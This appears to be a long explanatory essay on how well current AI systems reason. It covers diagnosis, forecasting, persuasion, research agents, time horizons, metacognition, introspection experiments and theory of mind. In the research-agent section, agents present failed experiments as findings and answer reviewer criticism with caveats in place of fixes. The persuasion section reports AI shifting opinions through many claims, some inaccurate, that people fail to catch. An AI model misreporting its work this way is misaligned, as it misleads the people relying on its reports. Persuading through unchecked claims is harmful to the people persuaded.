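*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared o1-preview and its successor o1 with doctors in six experiments. In one, o1-preview read five case descriptions and answered questions about what to do next, with a median score of 86%. In an earlier study using the same cases, doctors scored 34% with their usual reference works and 41% when they could also use GPT-4, about the same as GPT-4 alone (42%).

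The preprint's claim that the model was superhuman in every experiment is too strong. On six other cases, the model scored 97% against the doctors' 74%, but the difference was within the margin of error. It was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous conditions that nobody should miss. The journal *Science* published the study in April 2026 under a title without the word "superhuman".

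The most realistic experiment used the records of patients at a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced doctors each read what was known at the time and listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists, usually without being able to tell which came from a machine. According to epocrates, a medical news and reference service, the published version covers 76 patients. At triage, when patients first arrive, the model's list included the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the doctors. The model therefore succeeded on nine more patients than the better doctor.

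The model's advantage over the doctors shrank as more information came in. In the preprint, which covered 79 patients, the model led the better doctor by about 11 percentage points at triage and by about 4 on admission to the hospital. This suggests the model was particularly good at generating possibilities from very little evidence. But the comparison included only two doctors, which is too few to represent the profession.

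Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world". The computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro praised the study but objected to a press release about "emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he pointed out that the model offered second opinions on written records and did not manage patients or make decisions in real time. Brodeur and colleagues also say that emergency doctors often need to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient, rather than find the exact diagnosis.

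A model that talks to patients has to work out what to ask. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults had a text conversation with AMIE, a medical AI system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Doctors or other safety supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. All the patients used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it helped them.

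### Forecasting

Nobody can memorise the answer to a question about the future, so forecasting tournaments largely avoid contamination. Entrants give probabilities, for example that an American state will restrict the building of data centres by September. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 90% has an expected score of 0.25. On a single question the overconfident forecaster will still get the better score 70% of the time, so it takes many questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

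On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. AIs also took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best systems combine language models from several companies, which research different parts of a question and debate the answer. Developers can also test a system on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, and repeat the test with different instructions, which they couldn't do with a person who remembers the outcome.

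Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster's account of working with the AI company Preseen, credits these systems mainly with doing far more research. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The forecaster thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that AI needs less judgement because it can look up how often similar events have happened. The forecaster also compares the tournament results to exhibition matches. A winner among hundreds of entrants usually needs some luck.

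ForecastBench provides a second source of evidence by comparing AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were about level with them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. The company has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair. The institute had to use statistics to compare people and machines that answered different questions two years apart, and superforecasters might do better now, especially with help from AI.

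Some ForecastBench questions also come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's price, which is itself a good forecast. Dominus (2026) checked the results for 527 forecasters in August and found that 442 had done worse than the price they were shown and none had reliably beaten it. A program that just repeated the price would therefore have outscored most of them, so a good score on these questions doesn't show that a forecaster can reason.

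Decisions often depend on harder, conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the post still expected top superforecasters to be ahead. AI has probably caught up with the best forecasters on ordinary tournament questions, but there is no good evidence yet that it has done so on conditional ones.

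### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds more effectively than skilled persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than the ratings of people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

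| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The researchers recruited expert debaters and gave them several advantages. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

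The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world.

Persuading people is also different from reasoning well, since a debater who leaves out a doubtful statistic may be reasoning better and still lose. At full speed the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims, and people were bad at noticing inaccurate ones.

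In another experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later.

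### Creative thinking and open-ended research

Results on creativity tests depend even more on the scoring method. Latif and colleagues tested originality by asking o1-preview for unusual uses for a paperclip, a brick and a can. The model scored 2.98 and students scored 1.74, both on scales that run to 5, but the scores are not strictly comparable because trained people had rated the students' ideas and a program rated the model's. In a second test, the model had to find a word that links three others, as "match" links "same", "tennis" and "head". It solved seven out of ten questions, compared with 44% for people in an earlier study. Ten questions is a very small sample, and each has a single right answer, which is rare in creative work.

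Research requires choosing which ideas are worth pursuing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the characters that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differ from what it had seen before.

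Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions. They reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing, and people had to fix only one software bug. Their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But they tested those ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, gave up on them too early, and presented the failures as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, one of the researchers, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general negative conclusion "a huge leap".

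The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research, although they had more than half of their model budget left. The AI reviewer's quality is hard to judge because it might have rejected a good paper too.

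Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. No outside researcher had to answer the same questions in six days, so the study compares the agents with a conference's standard, not with a person under equal conditions. A second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

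AI-written papers have sometimes passed blind review. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because developers can submit many papers and reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' own study knew the questions thoroughly, so their rejections are more informative, but those rejections show only that these agents lacked the judgement for two projects.

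### Reliability on long tasks

Models generally become less reliable as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, then recorded how often each model succeeded at them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

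As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written like this:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

- P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the 50% time horizon.
- b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Setting P(t) to 80% gives t = h / 4^(1/b). If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and b is 1, its 80% horizon is four hours and its 99% horizon is less than ten minutes. If b is 0.6, its 80% horizon is about an hour and a half. These values of b are invented, but they show why a model that can sometimes do two days' work may still need supervision on much shorter jobs.

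Horizons have grown quickly. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A later correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they are a poor way to compare the strongest models.

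A model with a 50% success rate might succeed on half of its attempts at every task, in which case trying again would help, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks all involved software or research, while AI ability varies greatly between types of work. A 16-hour horizon in programming is therefore not evidence that a model can do 16 hours of a doctor's or a lawyer's work.

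### What kind of task it is

On short tasks with a clear answer, the best models reason better than most students and at least as well as many professionals. The emergency department results are for a 2024 model, so they probably understate what current models can do with the same records. Those results don't cover examining a patient or taking responsibility for treatment.

On long tasks, a lot depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone can detect it. A company with good tests can discard a model's failed programs, but a hospital can't try ten treatment plans on a patient and keep the one that works.

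Among tasks that depend on judgement, AI does well at forecasting and persuasion but has done badly at open-ended research. One possible reason is that forecasting and persuasion produce scores that developers can learn from. Tournament questions resolve within months, developers can reuse old ones, and a survey can measure a change of opinion within minutes. It can take years to find out whether a research idea was worth pursuing, and experts may disagree even then. Kirgis and colleagues think that an AI reviewer able to judge research reliably could lead to quick progress, because developers could use its verdicts as rewards in training. To find out whether such a reviewer already exists, researchers would need to test candidates on good papers as well as bad ones.

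## Can they reason about their own thinking and other people's?

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested drew general conclusions from a few failed attempts. The agents would have needed metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, to notice how little those attempts proved. Predicting what a reader will make of a paper takes theory of mind, or thinking about other people's thoughts. A system that reasons well about mathematics or medicine could still be bad at either.

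### Confidence in right and wrong answers

A system can be calibrated, with confidence that matches its success rate, and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The second ability is called metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure of it is the AUC, short for "area under the curve":

AUC = P(c₁ > c₀) + ½ P(c₁ = c₀)

Here c₁ is the system's confidence in a randomly chosen right answer, and c₀ is its confidence in a randomly chosen wrong answer. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one.

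The three invented systems below each answer the same 20 questions and get ten right.

| System | Confidence in its ten right answers | Confidence in its ten wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all ten | 50% for all ten | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 99% for all ten | 90% for all ten | No | 1 |
| C | 90% for nine, 10% for one | 90% for one, 10% for nine | Yes | 0.9 |

System B is very overconfident, but anyone who knows its track record can discard every answer it marks "90%" and keep only correct ones. Relabelling its two confidence levels would also fix its calibration. Relabelling can't separate System A's right answers from its wrong ones, because System A gives every answer the same number.

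Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, measured how well the probability that a language model gave to its chosen answer in multiple-choice tests predicted whether that answer was correct. The AUC ranged from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 0.75, so the models' internal confidence was at best a moderate guide to their mistakes.

### Acting on confidence

A model's confidence is also useful only if the model acts on it. Asking the model how sure it feels is a poor test, because it may be imitating the many people who describe their doubts in its training data. Psychologists can't ask an animal how sure it is, so they let it skip trials when it is unsure. Ackerman adapted this method to test 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

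In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate. It first gets the teammate's results on similar questions. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers, so the model should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the rest. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, half on science and half on obscure facts, so he knew which ones it tended to get right.

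A model could do well at this just by passing on questions that look hard, without monitoring itself. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations to measure how closely getting a question right earlier was related to choosing to answer it, after allowing for features such as the question's topic, its length and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. The correlations were never above 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. They were reliably above zero for many models, and newer models generally did better.

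A model can score badly on this measure either because its confidence signal is poor or because it ignores a good one. For the models whose probabilities were available, Ackerman also checked whether they delegated more when they had earlier spread their probability across several options. The correlation between the two reached almost 0.5 for the best model, so some models use a signal of their own uncertainty, though not very much.

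The models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models usually delegated too little, and some models did so even when the teammate had a perfect record. The game was meant to reward making the team more accurate than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

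Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test, hears that its answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. It does not see what it answered before, so it has to work out what it would have said and avoid that. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the earlier answer had merely been "lost in transmission". His score is:

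Lift = (g − n) / (1 − n)

- g is the share of answers the model changes after hearing that they were wrong.
- n is the share it changes in the neutral version.

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game scores 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, which is about the best any of the models did. Most of the higher scores could be explained in other ways, such as by the model adding randomness to its choices. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did well on both multiple-choice sets in a way that none of these explanations fitted.

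Even the successful models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of than answers they had been sure of. This is surprising, because a model that can predict its own answer should be able to avoid it most easily when it is sure of it. Perhaps the models could not suppress a strong answer even when they had reason to, which would be a failure of control rather than of monitoring.

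Ackerman's results show that these models wasted much of the information they had about their own reliability. He did not run either game with people, so the results don't show whether the models did worse than people would. The models are also more than a year old, and a developer could train a newer one to delegate well by rewarding the team's score.

### Reporting on activity inside the network

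Introspection, in which a system reports on its own internal states, is a more demanding kind of metacognition. A language model's explanation of its reasoning can be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described adding numbers by the method taught in school when it had used a different one. But one false report doesn't rule out accurate reports in other cases.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can monitor their own internal activity. They adapted neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which people see a score calculated from their own brain activity. When a language model processes a sentence, its activations (the numbers passing through the network) form a pattern. They chose one direction in the space of possible patterns and labelled each sentence 1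 or 0, depending on how far the model's activations pointed that way. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label a new one.

The small model Llama-3.1-8B got better at this as it saw more examples. It did best when the direction tracked whether the behaviour in the sentence was moral. It did worse with directions that had no obvious meaning, particularly those that accounted for little of the variation in its activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of what happens inside them.

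Even that may be an overstatement, because the activations depend on the sentence, so a model could learn the labels from the sentences alone, without monitoring its own activations. A person with no access to the network could probably guess the "moral" labels too. Li and colleagues don't claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by giving the model an internal state that nothing in the text could reveal. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2025, describes the procedure:

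1. Ask the model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract its average activations for other words. The remainder is a pattern that represents dust.
3. Start a new conversation and tell the model that someone may have injected a thought into its network.
4. Add the dust pattern to the model's activations, and ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

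Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought *before* mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. If the pattern first made the model write "dust", the model could infer from its own output that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when he used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

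Many of the failures were odd. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Strong injections made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, two of 50 replies suggested introspection.

He ruled out some simple explanations. Injected patterns did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The model also might have claimed to detect a thought just to get a chance to talk about the concept, so in another version he told it that it could choose any concept to discuss if it detected nothing. It still succeeded 18% of the time.

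These controls don't establish what the model detected. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state, doesn't come from reading earlier output, and draws on an internal representation *of* that state. He has only indirect evidence for the last condition. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald investigated a rival explanation, that the model reacts to the injection making the text in its context seem improbable. The model would then be detecting an anomaly, and it could name the concept because of an ordinary tendency to say the word.

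*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detecting an artificial injection relies on many signals spread through the network, and that models can do it only after the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some of that training also seems to hide the ability, since suppressing the signals that make a model refuse requests improved detection by about 50%. The paper also describes a study by Rivera and Africa in which models given a little training at the task detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, including ones they had not practised on. So the information is available for a model to use. But this training may not make a model better at judging its own arguments, since detecting an artificial injection is a narrow skill.

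In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model about it. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he also injected the pattern for bread into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended and gave a reason. The model therefore seems to check what it had been "planning" to say, and an experimenter can make that check give the wrong answer. People can be misled about their own choices in a similar way. In a well-known 2005 study, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred it.

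### Concepts a model can put into words

If models can report only some of their internal states, which ones? Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns that a model is ready to express in words, whether or not it does so. They measured how a small change at one layer would affect the last layer, where the model chooses its next token:

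J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

- h is the list of activations at one layer, for one token.
- h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one.
- The derivative is the amount by which h_final changes for each small change in h.
- The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. It picks out patterns that generally make a word more likely, and not just in one context.

With a tool called the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues multiply a model's activations by J and decode the result as if it came from the last layer, which produces a ranked list of words. "J-space" is their name for the part of the activations that a few of these word patterns can account for. It never makes up more than about 10% of the variation.

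In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The output contained only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "rugby".

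To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest, researchers split the full pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

The same patterns affect reasoning. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it identified the passage as French and gave the old currency as the franc, but it continued the passage in Spanish. Its ability to write Spanish therefore doesn't depend on the representation it uses to answer questions about the language.

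Human minds seem to have a similar division, since people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness, call the result a landmark. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) also lists differences from the brain, including having no body and no lasting memories of events. Anthropic studied its own models and invited the commentary, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on another model.

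However, a concept can be available for report without being a thought about a thought. The "seven" in the arithmetic experiment is about a number, and a model could hold it in the J-space without representing how reliable it is. Dehaene and Naccache see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. One is that the word "damn" appeared in the J-space when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told to avoid. They want to know whether the J-space also represents confidence, errors and the limits of the model's knowledge. If it does, researchers could check whether those representations guide a model in a task like the Delegate Game.

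### From second-order to fourth-order beliefs

Reasoning about other people's thoughts gets harder with each person added to the chain. Suppose a meeting moves from Monday to Tuesday. Uma emails Sam about it and copies Tom. Sam reads the email, but Tom doesn't. Vic sees Uma write to Sam but doesn't notice that she copied Tom.

- Sam believes the meeting is on Tuesday.
- Second order: Tom thinks that Sam believes it is on Monday, because he doesn't know about the email.
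- Third order: Uma thinks that Tom thinks that Sam believes it is on Tuesday, because she assumes Tom has read his copy.
- Fourth order: Vic thinks that Uma thinks that Tom thinks that Sam believes it is on Monday, because he assumes Uma left Tom out.

The answer flips at each order, so a solver who stops one person short will be wrong every time.

In 2024 Street and colleagues tested five language models on beliefs from the second to the sixth order. They wrote seven new short stories, each with true-or-false statements about what the characters thought and about plain facts. Thousands of British adults each read one story and judged one statement. GPT-4 did about as well as the adults overall and better at the sixth order, where it scored 93% to their 82%.

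GPT-4's lead at the sixth order is less impressive than it looks. The test had only 14 statements of that order, so one more mistake would have lowered GPT-4's score by seven percentage points. People may also fail at the sixth order only because they run out of working memory, as they do with deeply nested sentences. GPT-4's score is still good evidence that it could follow a long chain of "thinks that". The stories were new, so it could not have memorised the answers.

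### Models of minds or patterns of text

A model that succeeds like this may keep track of what each character knows and work out their beliefs from that, or it may have learnt how stories about mistaken beliefs usually go. Both methods give the same answer to an ordinary story, so researchers have to find cases where they would give different answers.

In 2023, after Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve standard false-belief stories, Tomer Ullman tested it on altered versions. In one of the original stories, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label and believes the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate. It also failed on other small changes, including one in which Sam had filled the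 bag herself. Its earlier successes evidently depended on the stories following their usual plot.

These failures don't show that later models also rely on a fixed plot. Kosinski's 2024 version had 40 tasks, each with eight closely matched stories, and in some of the stories the character's belief was true. A model had to get all eight right to pass a task, which it couldn't do by assuming the same plot every time. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

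A language model can recognise what someone knows and still fail to predict what they will do. Gu and colleagues showed this in 2024 with stories in which someone lacks an important piece of information. In one, Mary picks up a sealed can of crisps in a supermarket, and the crisps inside are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that people like Mary were unaware of the problem. But when asked what they would do next, such as pay for the can or report the mould, it was right only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 93.5% when the researchers reminded it of its answer about what the person knew and prompted it to reason from that.

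The result fits a model that has learnt to answer questions about beliefs but only loosely connects those answers to its predictions of behaviour. A defender of the first reading can say that GPT-4o had the right belief available and failed to use it. But people don't need reminding that a shopper can't see through a can, and using such knowledge unprompted is most of what theory of mind is for. All these models are over two years old, and a reasoning model would probably do better because it can give itself the reminder by writing out who knows what.

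Everyday interaction is a weaker test of reasoning about other people's thinking than it seems. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, nearly all the models passed more questions to a teammate with a better record, so they took account of its ability. But they could do this by counting the teammate's right answers, without any idea of what the teammate believed. The persuasion experiments have the same weakness, because the number of claims the AI made explained much of its advantage over the debaters.

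A better test would change one fact in the story about the meeting. If Tom secretly opens his copy of the email, he will think that Sam believes the meeting is on Tuesday, but Uma's and Vic's views should not change. A model that tracks each person's knowledge will change one answer out of four, and its predictions of what Tom does next should change accordingly. Researchers could also look inside the network for a representation of Tom's belief and replace it, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "Spanish" and "French". If the model then predicted that Tom would turn up on a different day and everyone else would behave as before, it would be hard to argue that it had only learnt how such stories are usually written.

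## Does a correct answer show understanding?

Suppose a model passed that test and correctly predicted what everyone in the story about the meeting would do. Some philosophers would still deny that it understood the story, because they think a machine can give every right answer without understanding any of them. Mathematicians have had a related argument since November, when computers certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain it. They mostly disagree about whether people understand the proof and how much that matters, not about whether Claude does.

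### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 John Searle imagined a person who knows only English, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person finds the matching characters in the rulebook, copies out the reply printed there and passes it back. The replies are so good that the people outside believe a Chinese speaker is in the room, but the person inside doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer following the same rules doesn't understand Chinese either, since it has nothing that the person lacks.

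The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion of the argument from a broad one. The narrow conclusion is that a program can make a computer appear to understand language but can't produce real understanding, because it only manipulates symbols by rules that don't depend on their meaning. The broad conclusion is that human minds result from biological processes, not from running programs, and that computers can at best simulate those processes.

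The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that although the person doesn't understand Chinese, the larger system they are part of does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese.

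But a thing can carry out a process without sharing its properties. A laptop can simulate an old games console, and the simulated console can crash while the laptop keeps working. Similarly, a person who had memorised the rulebook could answer questions in Chinese about a Chinese story, yet have no idea what it was about if asked in English. Searle can't use their ignorance to show that the process in their head doesn't understand the story, though this doesn't prove that it does.

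The thought experiment also makes the work sound much simpler than it is. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, has about 8 billion weights and needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token. A person doing one operation per second would take about 500 years to produce one token. It is hard to have a reliable intuition about what a process on that scale can or can't understand.

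If Searle is right, no test of a program's answers could show that it understands them. But his argument gives no reason to expect the answers to be wrong, because he assumes they are as good as a native speaker's. A simulated calculation still gives the right sum, even though, as Searle pointed out, a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Likewise, a proof accepted by the Lean proof checker is valid whether or not its author understood it.

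### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, that a machine counts as intelligent if a judge who converses with it by text can't tell it from a person.

Block imagined a machine that holds a table of every sensible conversation lasting, say, an hour. There are only finitely many, so in principle programmers could write them all down. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation in the table that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass the test, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who filled in the table.

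No one could build this machine. With just ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible 100-word conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block can reply that this doesn't matter, because he is asking what intelligence is. If a table of that size would lack intelligence despite its perfect answers, then good answers and intelligence are different things.

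That is a sound point about definitions, but it has little bearing on any machine that exists. At two bytes per weight, Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes, roughly the plain text of 20,000 books. That is too small to hold replies to more than a tiny fraction of the conversations people might have with it, so it must compute most replies by methods that cover many cases. Some of those methods may still be poor. Claude 3.5 Haiku used a small table to find the last digits of a sum, and other models rely on shortcuts that fail when a question changes slightly. Researchers have to vary the questions or look inside the network to tell poor methods from better ones.

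### Understanding as an ability

Philosophers don't agree on what understanding is, even within mathematics. In a June 2026 essay for Boston Review, Michael Harris notes that some define it as reconstructing the plan behind a proof, and others as having the abilities needed to reason successfully. The second definition is more useful for comparing people with machines because researchers can test for abilities.

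On this account, someone who understands an argument can explain, vary, apply and repair it. Take the classic proof that there are infinitely many primes, where multiplying the numbers from 1 to n and adding 1 gives a result whose prime factors are all larger than n. A person who understands the proof should be able to do the following:

- **Explain it.** Adding 1 matters because dividing the result by any number from 2 to n then leaves a remainder of 1.
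- **Vary it.** Subtracting 1 also works if n is at least 3. Adding 2 doesn't, because the result is then even and has 2 as a factor.
- **Apply it.** Multiplying the product by 4 and subtracting 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. At least one of its prime factors must leave the same remainder, and that factor is again larger than n. So there are infinitely many primes of this kind.
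- **Repair it.** A student might write that the result is always prime. It isn't, since 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25, but the proof works if the student claims only that the result has a prime factor larger than n.

Someone who can recite the proof but do none of these things has memorised it, while someone who can explain it but not apply it partly understands it. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and a machine can have more of it than one person and less than another.

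Searle would say that the room could do all four and still understand nothing. If he is right, the room must lack something other than skill at reasoning, such as conscious experience. Block's table could also do all four, but only if its programmers had anticipated every follow-up question, and each extra question makes the table many times larger.

Some evidence suggests that current systems have these abilities. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems whose solutions they have never posted online. Four AI systems that used models available in May attempted the second batch of ten problems. Experts marked the solutions for correctness and exposition, and at least one system received a passing mark on seven of the ten. This is a good test of whether systems can apply what they know, because the problems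 were new.

Explanation seems to be AI systems' weakest point. Tao says that AI-written proofs often give too much detail on trivial steps and too little on the new idea, or even obscure it. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared human and AI proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and found that they were more likely to differ when the proof was more complex. An AI system may still understand its proof well by its own standards, but an unfamiliar style makes that understanding harder for people to judge.

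For the Riemann hypothesis, the evidence comes from what people did with AI after the announcement, which McBurnett (2026) lists in *After the heroes*. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to number fields (number systems that extend the fractions), though it took three published theorems as given. About ninety people and their coding agents translated Masullo's rival proof into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so the argument assumed what it was supposed to prove. This work involved applying one argument and finding the faults in another, but people chose and directed it, so it isn't clear how much of the ability belonged to the AI.

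### Proofs that nobody has read through

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something mathematicians can share, understand and learn from. Their main reason is that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can check every step themselves. No one can do this with 17 million lines of code, so a mathematician who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted the proof is trusting a program.

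This difference is real but smaller than it sounds. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already trust one another's results outside their own fields, and anyone can rerun the checkers, which are short enough for people to read. The November case was new because no person had grasped the whole argument, whereas in ordinary mathematics there is usually somebody to ask.

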